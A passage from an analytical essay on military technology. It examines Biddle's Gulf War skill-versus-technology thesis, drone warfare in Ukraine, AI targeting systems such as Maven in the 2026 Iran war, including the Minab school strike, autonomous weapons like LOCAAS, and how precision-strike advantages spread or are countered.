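Two of the replies defended air power, one by Thomas Keaney and the other by Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts, who had himself worked on the U.S. Air Force's survey. All three men objected that Biddle had relied on a single battle and neglected the air campaign. Mahnken and Watts wrote that bombing had left the Iraqi army "blinded, bloodied, pinned down, and frustrated" and that the units still able to fight made no difference to the outcome. They put more weight on "situation awareness", or how well each side understood what was happening around it.

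Biddle replied that a blinded and pinned-down army could not have moved roughly five divisions into the path of the main American attack after the ground offensive began. Iraqi troops had also fought poorly against Iran, which posed almost no threat from the air, so bombing did not cause their lack of skill. The battle he simulated, 73 Easting, covered about 15 kilometres of a front more than 80 kilometres long, but the fighting elsewhere on that front had similar results. The simulation was only one of his tests, and he had used it alongside evidence from the rest of the war.

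These are good answers about the ground fighting. Mahnken and Watts also cited prisoners who said that two or three more weeks of bombing would have forced the Iraqi army to withdraw for lack of supplies. Biddle is right that this is unproven, but the ground offensive began before anyone could find out. If the prisoners were right, air power might have won with even fewer coalition deaths, and how Iraqi crews dug in their tanks would have mattered little.

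The third critic, Daryl Press, argued that either technology or skill would have been enough on its own. His evidence for skill was the battle at the Burqan oil field, where Marines with older equipment defeated an Iraqi counterattack without loss. For technology, he cited Wadi al-Batin, where M1A1s won at short range against tanks that he thought could not penetrate the M1A1's armour.

Biddle answered that defeating a clumsy attack is much easier than assaulting prepared positions, which is what the coalition did in most of its ground battles. At Wadi al-Batin, at least 76 Iraqi tanks scored only between four and eleven hits, but they destroyed four M1A1s by hitting the thinner armour at the side or rear. A skilled army would have tried to hit the tanks there on purpose.

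Biddle makes the stronger argument about the M1A1. He also points out that Press was explaining why the war was one-sided, while he himself was explaining an unprecedentedly low loss rate. But Press's less demanding question may be more useful to a government that wants a decisive edge. Israel won the 1967 war in six days, and few governments would reject such a victory because the loss rate was ten times the coalition's.

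### What this implies for narrow AI

If Biddle is right, an army that adopts narrow AI should expect lopsided victories over unskilled enemies and much smaller gains against equally skilled ones. Software that recognises vehicles in drone video would be devastating against an army that parks its tanks in the open, but it would find far fewer real targets if that army dispersed, hid and used decoys well.

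In his reply to Press, Biddle also says he suspects that the Iraqis would have done about as badly with American equipment if they had used it no better than their own. He accepts that an army with hopelessly outdated weapons would lose. But on his account the coalition needed advanced weapons and a large advantage in skill, not a technological lead as large as the one it had.

This weakens Aschenbrenner's use of the Gulf War to show how decisive a lead of 20 to 30 years can be. It also means buying the same AI as a rival might not protect a badly trained army. None of the simulation runs gave the Iraqis American tanks, so this part of Biddle's argument is still a conjecture, though Eytan's remark about swapping weapons is consistent with it.

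Rochlin and Demchak give another reason to expect the technology to achieve less against a strong opponent. The coalition's weapons depended on large bases and communication links that Iraq hardly disturbed. A more capable enemy would attack them, and a force that can't fight well without them may fail suddenly. AI that depends on remote computers or a steady supply of data would share this weakness.

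The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) applies Biddle's argument to AI and concludes that military skills will become more important as autonomous weapons spread.

### The evidence from Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is a better test of this prediction than the Gulf War, because neither side has anything like the coalition's advantage in skill. In Military Times' *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023), Biddle estimated that Ukrainian artillery, often using drones to find targets, had caused about eight Russian casualties per hundred rounds, compared with about three per hundred in the Second World War and two in the First. He saw a gradual rise over a century rather than a sudden jump.

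Tank losses also looked consistent with those of earlier wars. Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half of their original tanks in a year and a half, whereas Germany in 1943 lost 113 per cent of the number it had at the start of the year.

In a talk recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Military Strategy in the Contemporary World* (2023), Biddle included AI among the new technologies that people expected to transform the war in Ukraine, but argued that the way armies used their equipment explained more. Attackers broke through shallow defences with few reserves and failed against deep ones, although the equipment was essentially the same. He said Russia kept most of its piloted aircraft away from Ukrainian air defences because suppressing such defences takes a great deal of practice, which Russian pilots had not had. Air supremacy, which counts as technology in the 73 Easting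 runs, therefore depends partly on skill.

CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024) similarly concluded that drones had given neither side in Ukraine a decisive edge, partly because both kept adapting. At the time, most drones still had human pilots and were not part of a broad network.

Biddle's artillery figures are out of date because drones now do most of the killing, according to Small Wars Journal's *How the United States is Learning from Drone Warfare in Ukraine* (2026). Defense.info's *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force* reports defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon's view that Ukraine has "revolutionized the close fight". Mass-produced drones have replaced artillery there, and hardly anything can move unseen along a 600-mile front. Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds that drones are changing Ukraine's doctrine and force structure, the kinds of change Marshall thought a military revolution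 required.

Eric Schmidt goes further in Noema's *The Warfare Of The Future Is Already Here*, calling the arrival of AI and drones "the largest revolution in military affairs in history", though he has founded companies that develop such drones.

Biddle's description of steady, gradual change looks less convincing than it did in 2023. If soldiers can hide but can hardly move without being seen, skilful use of cover protects a defender much more than it helps an attacker. His prediction about evenly matched forces has held up better. War on the Rocks argues that drones have produced stalemate rather than decisive manoeuvre, and CSIS's *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield* predicts that future wars will look more like a contest of measure and countermeasure than like Medina Ridge.

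Threat Beat's *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver* raises the possibility that drones dominate because the armies facing them manoeuvre badly. It compares drones with medieval cavalry, which some historians think dominated because disciplined infantry had disappeared. If the comparison is right, a better-trained army might break the stalemate with the same equipment.

### Could AI supply the missing skill?

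Biddle treats skill as something only people have. AI could give weapons some skill too, by doing some of the things Iraqi soldiers did badly.

Aiming is the easiest of these skills to replace. According to the U.S. Army War College's *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, Russia claimed by mid-2024 that its Lancet strike drone hit its targets 77.7 per cent of the time. The Lancet used smuggled Western computing modules for autonomous targeting. Even if the real rate was much lower, such a weapon would have hit far more often than the Iraqi gunners did at Wadi al-Batin.

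The two mistakes at 73 Easting would be harder to correct with software. A simple program could sound an alarm when a forward post misses its check-in, but Iraqi commanders could have followed the same rule with a clock and a radio. An army that ignores a missed check-in might also ignore the alarm. Image-recognition software could show a commander which of his tanks were visible from the air, but his soldiers would still have to dig them in.

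Buying software is also easier than learning to use it. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) identifies eight bottlenecks that slow AI adoption even in the American armed forces. In *Innovation and Adaptation*, Bolton and Nagl see great promise in the new technology used in Ukraine, but find that each year of the war has also reinforced the value of mission command, which relies on junior leaders' judgement.

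More general systems might replace more of this skill. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who writes about autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that he expects AI to take on more of the "cognitive dimensions" of war over time. A general AI agent at a headquarters could look for any mistake the army was making, including those nobody had built a tool to find. It could notice the sand mounds, the missing check-ins and the absent artillery support together.

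A narrow tool corrects one kind of mistake. In the 73 Easting simulations where the Americans kept all their technology, correcting one of the two Iraqi mistakes made little difference, but correcting both led to heavy American losses. If real battles work the same way, an army facing a technologically superior opponent will gain most from narrow AI if it is already close to competent. An army as weak as Iraq's would then need many such tools working at once.

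## What people contributed and what AI targeting software takes over

In 1991 people did nearly all the thinking in the coalition's air campaign, from deciding what to bomb to judging whether the strikes had worked. Software now does some of that work, and the US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026 was its largest test so far.

### Choosing targets in 1991

The planning volume of the U.S. Air Force's survey traces the air campaign to older contingency plans for the region and to Internal Look, an exercise the regional American command held only days before Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The older plans provided no response to the invasion. In early August, air planners proposed Instant Thunder, an attack on Iraq from the air alone. It was the American commander's only offensive plan for the first month of the crisis, and planners later used it as the blueprint for the final campaign.

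Planners started from the president's objectives and asked what Iraq's government and army depended on. They turned the answers into sets of targets, then looked for particular buildings in each set. The telephone exchange in Baghdad became a target because somebody had worked out that Iraqi commanders would struggle without it, which no machine in the force could have done.

The planners had more than five months for this work. They spent an extraordinary amount of that time on the first 48 hours of the war and planned the last two phases in surprisingly little detail. A shortage of time may partly explain this imbalance, but the survey team also saw the imbalance as a sign that the planners expected air power to achieve the objectives by itself.

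Once the war began, staff had to write a daily order assigning missions, which ran to hundreds of pages and took about two days to prepare. The Navy's carriers could not receive it electronically, so aircraft flew copies out to them. A two-day delay hardly matters when the target is a bridge, but a tank battalion can move in that time. Kill boxes got around this delay by letting pilots choose targets on the spot.

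Getting information to the planners was another bottleneck. The survey calls the relationship between intelligence analysts and planners "less than satisfactory". Analysts often lacked detailed or recent information about Iraq, and the planners worked in great secrecy and excluded them from much of the process. As a result, the planners made wrong assumptions about how Iraq would use its mobile Scuds and how quickly damage reports would arrive. Faster image analysis would not have fixed this, because the planners were barely talking to the analysts who knew about the targets.

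Damage assessment had a similar weakness. GAO records that wartime assessments counted 16 of the 21 known nuclear, biological and chemical sites as destroyed. After the war, United Nations inspectors found a much larger nuclear programme than the target list had suggested. Even if the assessments were right about every listed site, they could still have given commanders a false picture of the nuclear programme as a whole.

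### The AI of 1991

The coalition did use one program that its developers called AI. The Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, or DART, helped the American military plan the movement of troops and equipment to the Gulf. Planners gave it a list of units and the dates they had to arrive, and it estimated whether the available ships and aircraft could carry everything in time. If not, planners changed the list and tried again.

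Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, write that DART handled up to 50,000 vehicles, people and items of cargo at once, and produced in hours a plan that would have taken weeks with older methods. A US Department of Commerce report stated that this one deployment repaid everything the government had spent on AI research over 30 years, though that claim depends on how one prices the weeks saved.

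DART's scheduling task suited narrow software for much the same reason that steering a bomb does. The units, dates and ship capacities were all numbers, and anyone could check whether a schedule broke a limit. People still decided which divisions to send and for what purpose.

### A weapon that searched for its own targets

After the Scud hunt failed, the US Air Force and DARPA worked on a weapon that would search for targets itself. The Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) was a small flying munition of about 100 pounds. A laser in its nose scanned the ground and measured the distance to each point, which gave the shapes of objects there. Software compared these shapes with a stored catalogue of targets, such as missile launchers and armoured vehicles. If the software found a match, the weapon attacked.

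The developers wanted each one to search 50 square kilometres after a launch from up to 100 kilometres away. Watts reports that they expected target recognition to be the hardest part and that it went surprisingly well. In late 2005 the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, estimated a price of about $75,000 each for an order of 50,000, up from an original goal of $33,000.

Five LOCAAS could have searched all the ground that a Scud launcher could reach in the ten minutes after firing. At $75,000 each, the five together would have cost roughly a quarter of the price of one modern Tomahawk. Iraqi decoys would still have been a problem, because the LOCAAS laser measures shape and a decoy of the right shape can easily fool it.

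The Air Force was uneasy about releasing a weapon that nobody could call back, so it insisted on adding a data link to LOCAAS. A crew that has dropped a laser-guided bomb can still turn the laser away in the last seconds, but it had no such control over the original LOCAAS. According to Aviation Week's *LOCAAS named top priority, plans data link demo*, the programme's future might depend on adding a "man-in-the-loop", even as it became the Air Force's top priority in armament development. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a successful test of the version with the data link in Florida, in which the weapon flew more than 40 nautical miles in 15 minutes, searched an area and reported the targets it had identified.

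The Air Force never bought LOCAAS. By 2013 Watts attributed this to qualms about losing human oversight, even within an area of 100 square kilometres. He had been more tentative in 2007, when he inferred a "cultural reluctance" from the demand for a data link and from the Army's apparent decision to drop its own version, and allowed that cost might also have influenced the Army. His explanation is plausible but incomplete. If the data link had restored human control, concerns about oversight alone should not have ended the programme, and the price had also more than doubled. But a link that needs an attentive operator for every weapon, and that an enemy can jam, removes much of what made LOCAAS attractive.

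People are now having the same argument about LUCAS, an American attack drone. The Washington Times (2026) reports that it can finish its route when jammed and carry out a lethal strike without human oversight. Senator Mark Kelly wants a clear answer about this before production grows. A member of the team that developed the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons says LUCAS is not one.

### From a video feed to an approved strike

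Most military AI today helps people choose targets, which are then attacked with other weapons. Project Maven began in 2017 because American drones and satellites were collecting far more video and imagery than analysts could review. Google worked on the project until 2018, when it withdrew after protests over its role. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over, and its Maven Smart System is now the main American targeting platform.

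Suppose a drone films a missile launcher parked beside a warehouse. The video goes into Maven along with radar data, satellite images, intercepted signals and written reports. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, counts nine major sensor systems that feed Maven. The software puts everything on one map by place and time, so an analyst who clicks on the warehouse can see what each source recorded there.

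Detection models then search the images. These are neural networks that developers have trained on pictures in which people marked the objects of interest. In a new frame, a model draws a box around the launcher and attaches a label and a score for how well the object fits that label. The operator sets the minimum score at which a box appears. A lower minimum finds more launchers but also produces more false alarms.

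When targets are rare, even a good detector can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose an area contains 10 launchers and 5,000 lorries, and the detector flags 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the lorries. It will flag nine launchers and 50 lorries, so only about 15 per cent of its alarms are correct. Combining sources helps, because an alarm deserves much more attention if an intercepted radio signal typical of a missile unit comes from the same spot.

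An analyst who accepts a detection adds it to a target list that other headquarters can see. Before such systems, staff often copied coordinates from one program to another, which was slow and error-prone. Software can then compare range, warhead and time of arrival to suggest which aircraft or missile battery should attack. This step is closer to DART than to image recognition. Finally, a person with the authority to approve the strike accepts or rejects it. If they approve it, the order goes to the unit, and new images come back for damage assessment.

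*Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco's report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the targeting cell of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps with the one that ran strikes in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It reports that with Maven, about 20 people matched the output of more than 2,000. However, the corps developed this way of working largely through exercises, where the enemy does less to mislead the staff and a wrong decision kills nobody. A 99 per cent reduction in staff would be much harder to believe in a real war, but even a tenfold reduction would free most of them for other work.

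### A vehicle near Barisha

The first detection models were less than 30 per cent accurate in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 per cent, according to journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*, as relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

An accurate detection can also lead to a bad strike. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of their sensors were pointed at the compound. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor told NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died and he lost an arm. The US military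 rejected his claim.

The detector correctly recognised a vehicle on the road. But the commander had to judge, during a raid, whether the people in it were fighters coming to help al-Baghdadi, a question that might never have come up without Maven.

### What a language model adds

By 2026 Maven also included Claude, Anthropic's language model. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* calls Claude an "additional reasoning layer". According to Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), Maven's algorithms pick out possible targets from satellite and other data, and Claude helps planners sort the information and decide on targets and priorities.

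A detector can label an object as a launcher, but it cannot read text. A language model can search thousands of written reports and connect them with the detectors' findings. For example, an officer might ask which of forty suspected launch sites have been active in the past week, and whether any report mentions civilians nearby. An essay from the Hoover Institution points out that such models also let people without specialist training query a complex dataset in ordinary language.

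The version of Maven that reached Somalia in 2017 was narrow AI inside ordinary mapping software. The 2026 version includes Claude, a general model that can also write software or translate a poem, but Claude only advises people and does not carry a campaign through many steps by itself. Maven as a whole is therefore now neither narrow AI nor a general AI agent. It would become a general AI agent if commanders set a goal and let it task the sensors, choose the targets and assign the weapons to achieve it.

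This makes the Iran war hard to use as evidence for either lesson drawn from 1991. Its speed doesn't prove that narrow AI is enough, because a general model, Claude, was also in use. Nor does it prove the case for general AI, because nobody has published a breakdown of what Claude did and what the detectors and the shared map would have achieved without it.

### A thousand targets in a day

American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026, and more than 13,000 within 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded them, said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. The Washington Institute also cites General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force special operations, who said AI had cut the time to get intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Both men were describing single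 steps, and the slowest step still limits how quickly a strike can be carried out.

Arquilla puts the average in the opening weeks at about 500 targets a day. One person examining them around the clock would have had just under three minutes for each. He thinks this haste explains why bombs hit so many schools and hospitals. The Air Force's eventual goal is 1,000 targets an hour, which would leave that person under four seconds for each.

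The calculation is correct, but no headquarters has to handle targets one at a time. The number of review teams it needs at any moment is:

teams = targets per day × minutes per review ÷ 1,440

At 500 targets a day, ten or eleven teams could give every target half an hour, and the American armed forces could easily staff that many. At 1,000 targets an hour, the same half hour would require 500 teams working at once, so people would become the limit. Whatever went wrong in the spring of 2026, the number of targets alone did not force anyone to rush. Commanders could have assigned more reviewers, although that would have offset some of the software's staff savings.

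The tempo also had a precedent. Watts counts some 43,000 separate strikes by American forces in the 43 days of the Gulf War, or about 1,000 a day. The two rates are not directly comparable, because one target could receive several strikes. Pilots in 1991 also found many of their own targets in the kill boxes. Still, the coalition could attack at high volume without AI because it had many aircraft and people. AI seems to have reduced the number of people needed to find and process targets, and the time it takes for a new target to reach a crew.

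### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to UN and Iranian officials cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), the strike killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them children under 12. Arquilla puts the toll at 150, including 120 children.

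The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Livingstone cites Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which shows that the building was once inside the base and that a wall separated the two by 2016. An intelligence file from before the wall would have shown the building as part of a military site.

In Arquilla's account of what went wrong, the AI drew on data from before the school opened, and the people who approved the strike did not check recent satellite images. He calls it a "man-machine failure". *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) describes press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September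 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

Arquilla and the officials both mention outdated intelligence, which fits what the satellite images show. This does not settle how much AI contributed, because a human planner using an old file could make the same mistake just as easily. In 1991, planners without any AI sent precise bombs into the Al Firdos shelter. AI could have made the mistake more likely if staff trusted a recommendation more than they would have trusted the file behind it, or if faster processing left them less time to question it. Only the Pentagon's records could show whether either happened.

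Narrow AI might also have prevented the strike. Comparing old and new satellite images and flagging a wall that appears only in the new one is a bounded task, much like the scene matching in a Tomahawk. But people would still have had to decide that every old file needed this check before a strike, and act on the warning.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Supporters of AI targeting often argue that it protects civilians. Airwars, an organisation that records civilian harm, tested that claim against its data on Somalia and published the result in November 2026. In response, a Palantir spokesperson called Maven's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war".

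Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007. According to Manson, Maven arrived at an American base there in December 2017. The study compares the two years before that date with the two years after.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

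Much of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 25 deaths in 64 strikes, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The remaining 19 deaths reflect a rise in deaths per strike from about 0.39 to 0.52. With so few strikes, a change from one in seven to slightly over one in five could easily be due to chance.

In 2017 President Trump also declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. These changes alone could account for the whole increase. To separate their effect from Maven's, a researcher would need to know which strikes used Maven. The Pentagon rarely discloses that and may not always know. In March 2026 a military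 spokesperson told Airwars (2026) and The Independent that there was "no way of knowing" whether AI had contributed to particular strikes.

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm. This is a fair reading of the data, though looser rules could have hidden a real improvement. He does not claim that Maven killed civilians, and the study does not show that it did. The increase in strikes may be the more important finding. One of Maven's purposes was to find more targets, and if a military uses better detection to attack more often, civilian deaths can rise even when each strike becomes safer.

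### Judgement or delay

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, a political scientist and former US Navy intelligence officer, divide a decision into data, prediction and judgement. Prediction fills in missing information, such as whether the object under a net is a launcher. Judgement settles what matters, such as whether destroying the launcher is worth the risk to the house next door. When a product gets cheaper, the things people use with it tend to become more valuable. By the same logic, AI makes prediction easier, so Goldfarb and Lindsay expect good data and human judgement to matter more in war as AI spreads.

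They also say automation should work for tasks with good data and clear goals, as in much of logistics, and DART fits that description. The most dangerous combination is a clear goal with poor data, because everyone feels confident enough to move fast. They call the result premature automation. If the reports about an outdated file are right, Minab was close to this. It was easy to judge a Revolutionary Guard base a legitimate target, but the file was wrong about what the building was.

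In Georgia Tech's article on the Iran war, Lindsay adds that seeing further and striking faster gives a military far more information to process, and that digital systems are only as good as the organisations that use them. The quarrel between planners and analysts in 1991 supports his view, as does The Washington Institute's conclusion that analysts must know when to question the machine's recommendations.

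The opposing view starts from the same facts. If software finds and matches targets in seconds, people cause almost all the remaining delay. The Hoover Institution's essay calls people a possible "chokepoint" and describes AI agents as a way to remove it. A commander might tell an agent to win control of the air. The agent would break that goal into tasks, direct the sensors and weapons, and change the plan as results came in. If the enemy's staff still approved each strike, a force using such agents could act several times before the enemy responded once.

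The essay itself gives a strong reason for caution. AI becomes less reliable the more a situation differs from its training data, and war constantly produces such situations. Language models have weakened this objection since 2022 because they can handle many situations that no one built them for. They have also blurred the line between prediction and judgement. A model that ranks forty targets by importance is already doing part of what Goldfarb and Lindsay expected people to do, even if an officer signs the list.

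How much delay matters depends on the target. Air defence systems such as Patriot have had fully automatic modes for decades, because an incoming missile leaves no time for discussion and little else in the sky looks like one. A Scud launcher that will be gone in five minutes is a harder case, because it can look like a fuel lorry. For a naval base that has stood in the same place for years, another hour of checking makes almost no difference, so removing people from that decision would save very little time that matters.

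Before an officer approved a strike on an old site, a general agent could check the newest satellite image, local maps and school listings, and report anything that conflicted with the target file. Assigning one agent to each target would make up for the shortage of reviewers, even at 1,000 targets an hour. But thousands of copies of the same model would tend to miss the same things, and an officer with four seconds to read each report could not realistically notice what they had missed.

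## How long the American lead lasted and how fast AI leads erode

The United States still had a near-monopoly on long-range strike in 2013, even though observers in the early 1990s had good reason, based on military history, to expect that other powers would soon copy American precision strike. Watts points out that the Royal Navy invented carrier aviation during the First World War, but the United States and Japan had overtaken it by the late 1930s. The American monopoly on atomic weapons ended in 1949.

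Governments spending heavily on military AI want to know whether a lead in AI would last as long as the American lead in precision strike. Two decades was enough time for the United States to rebuild its whole force around its advantage, but a six-month lead in AI might end before the first units finished training.

### Why so few countries followed

Watts thinks the spread was slow partly because hardly anyone else needed the whole system. The United States had commitments around the world, and after 2001 it fought two long wars far from home. Russia probably had the technical ability to build the system, but after the Cold War it had little money, and its wars in Chechnya and Georgia did not require long-range strikes. Britain and France could also have built it but chose not to pay for it.

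His other explanation is that battle networks are hard to build and keep working in combat. American special forces practised during years of manhunts after 2001, and few other countries had a comparable reason to practise.

The first of these explanations provides little evidence of how hard the system is to copy, because it describes countries that never seriously tried. A lead that depends on rivals' lack of interest can end as soon as a rival becomes interested, and China had been working on precision strike since the 1990s. The difficulty of building networks protects a lead better, because even a determined rival has to overcome it.

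Weapons have also become harder to copy. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue this in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), rejecting the common view that a rising power can save time and money by copying the leader's research. Before the First World War, Germany built battleships comparable to Britain's. A century later, China was struggling to match American stealth fighters, even though foreign investment, global trade and a large espionage effort should have made copying easier.

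Andrea and Mauro Gilli attribute the difference to complexity. A modern weapon has hundreds of thousands of components, and a tiny mistake in one can ruin the whole weapon. In the interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady 2019), Mauro Gilli gives the examples of impurities in a turbine blade and the wrong water for rinsing a new weld. Either detail may be missing from stolen drawings. China had worked on fighter engines since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion on them in a decade, but he said its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests.

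Much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, meaning engineers learned it through experience and never wrote it down. In War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli quote a remark by the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen".

Their argument explains jet engines well, but it led them to misjudge drones. In the 2019 interview, Mauro Gilli said the debate about drone warfare had "almost completely faded away". He said this was because basic countermeasures worked against drones, reliable drones were hard to develop, and most countries lacked the communications to use them. Within a few years, drones were causing most of the deaths in the war in Ukraine.

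He was right that jamming would be a serious problem, and his other reasons still apply to large drones flown by satellite link. But an FPV drone needs only a short-range radio link. So if a much simpler weapon can do enough of the same work, the complexity of the best existing weapon is a poor guide to how long a lead will last.

### The half that anyone could buy

Short-range guided weapons, which don't need a fast network to hit a fixed target, spread much faster. Watts listed ten countries that made them by 2013, including India and Iran. The United States could not stop this spread by restricting its satellite navigation signals, because Russia had restored its own satellite system in 2011 and China and Europe were building theirs.

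Watts also predicted that some of these weapons would reach armed groups such as Hezbollah. The Houthis in Yemen have since used such weapons, attacking merchant ships in the Red Sea with missiles and drones from late 2023. The ships were moving, but merchant ships normally broadcast their positions, which gives an attacker much of the targeting information that a battle network would otherwise have to provide.

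Price greatly affects how freely even a rich country can use guided weapons. Watts gives average costs, including development, from American plans at the end of 2011. The totals are those costs multiplied by the planned quantities.

| Weapon | Cost each | Planned number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| JDAM, a satellite-guidance kit for ordinary bombs | $26,641 | 232,875 | $6.2 billion |
| GMLRS guided rocket | $145,928 | 43,936 | $6.4 billion |
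| Excalibur guided artillery shell | $223,322 | 7,508 | $1.7 billion |
| Tactical Tomahawk cruise missile | $1,448,277 | 4,961 | $7.2 billion |

The plan included 47 times as many JDAM kits as Tomahawks, but the Tomahawks cost more in total. Rising prices can also shrink an order. The Army wanted more than 30,000 Excalibur shells before their cost rose sharply.

The kit is cheap partly because an aircraft carries the bomb most of the way, while a cruise missile flies there itself. The United States could rely on cheap bombs because its aircraft could usually get close to their targets. In the four air campaigns between 1991 and 2003, it used about 53,700 guided weapons. More than 78 per cent were laser-guided or satellite-guided bombs, and only about 3 per cent were long-range cruise missiles. A country that cannot control the air would need many more of these expensive missiles.

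Even the cheap weapons can run short. By the ninth week of the war in Afghanistan in late 2001, American forces had used about half of their roughly 10,000 JDAM kits. They were using about 2,400 a month while the factory made 750, so the remaining kits would have lasted about three months. The manufacturer raised production to 2,000 a month by October 2002, and the Pentagon opened a second production line the following year to bring the total to 5,000 a month.

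The United States could do this because it had a working factory that its enemy could not attack. A country that imports its guided weapons would have to ask its supplier for more during a war. Watts doubted that even China could easily replace the 40 or 50 DF-21 missiles it might fire in one day.

### Opponents who did not need to copy

An opponent can also reduce the value of precision weapons without building a similar force. Iraq did this on a small scale in 1991 with decoys and buried cables, and China has since done it on a very large scale.

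According to Chinese state television, China's missile forces had about 5,000 kilometres of tunnels by 2010, half of them added in the previous 15 years. A bomb that lands within a metre of its aim point is of limited use against a missile at an unknown location inside a mountain. Watts expected that destroying missiles in these tunnels would take far more weapons than destroying the same number in the open.

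China also built missiles to keep American forces at a distance. In 2012 the Pentagon estimated that China had 1,000 to 1,200 short-range ballistic missiles, which could reach Taiwan, and 75 to 100 DF-21s, which could reach American air bases such as Kadena in Okinawa, Japan.

Aircraft carriers are much harder targets than air bases because a missile needs updates on the ship's position during flight. Over-the-horizon radars can detect a group of ships far out at sea, but their wavelengths are too long to locate a ship accurately enough for the missile. Chinese writers therefore expected satellites to supply the updates. When Watts wrote in 2013, China had not yet tested the whole process of finding and hitting a ship moving at sea.

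The threat of missile attack can help China even if no missile hits a carrier. Suppose American commanders respond by operating from ships and airfields 1,000 nautical miles (about 1,850 kilometres) from the target. An aircraft cruising at 500 knots would need four hours to fly there and back, compared with a little over an hour from 300 nautical miles. It could deliver far fewer bombs in a day. F-16s and F/A-18s would also have to refuel in the air, because they struggle to fly out even 600 nautical miles and return with a realistic load. Commanders could use cruise missiles instead, but their stocks might soon run out.

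Defenders also tend to benefit from the difference in price. Gady suggested to the two researchers that China gets more for its money, since an anti-ship missile costs at most a little over $1 million and the newest American carrier more than $13 billion. Mauro Gilli accepted that countermeasures are often cheaper, but pointed out that China was building its own carriers. He argued that China either does not fully trust the missiles or is wasting money, though he also raised the possibility that it wants carriers for more ambitious purposes than keeping the Americans away. China's neighbours could use the same method against it. Watts thought that Japan, or Vietnam with American help, could make nearby waters too dangerous for Chinese forces.

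Chinese military theorists consider attacks on the enemy's battle network the most important task. Rivals have found the network the hardest part of the American system to copy, but they may not need to copy it if they can jam its radio links or destroy its satellites.

### Measured losses in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine was the first in which an enemy could jam American satellite-guided weapons on a large scale. A satellite navigation signal is weak by the time it reaches the ground, so a transmitter much closer to the weapon can drown it out. Russian jammers transmit upwards in a cone, and a shell or bomb that passes through the cone may lose track of its position.

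In early 2023 more than half of Ukraine's Excalibur shells hit their targets, according to confidential Ukrainian assessments obtained by The Washington Post. Over the next several months the share fell below 10 per cent, and Ukraine stopped using the shell. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, reported a steeper decline to Congress in March 2024. Isegoria's *The peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024) quotes his figures of 70 per cent at first and 6 per cent after six weeks.

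These accounts differ on the starting hit rate and how fast it fell, but in each, very few shells hit by the end. The exact final rate is uncertain because crews were firing far fewer Excaliburs by then and observers did not see where many of them landed.

The fall in accuracy also removed the economic case for the shell. At the 2011 price, each hit costs about $320,000 in shells when 70 per cent of them hit, but $3.7 million when only 6 per cent do, which is more than the price of two Tomahawks.

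The satellite-guided JDAM lost accuracy too, but it recovered. Ukraine began using it in February 2023, and within weeks jamming made some bombs miss by up to three-quarters of a mile. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* describes leaked American documents that pointed to the same problem. In May the United States and the manufacturer supplied an improved version. Russia then strengthened its jamming, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July, but The Washington Post reports that it was above 60 per cent for much of the year.

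Other weapons did better. Nearly 90 per cent of the GBU-39 small bombs dropped from Ukrainian aircraft hit their targets. The British Storm Shadow missile was less vulnerable to jamming because it has two other ways of navigating, including a stored map of the terrain.

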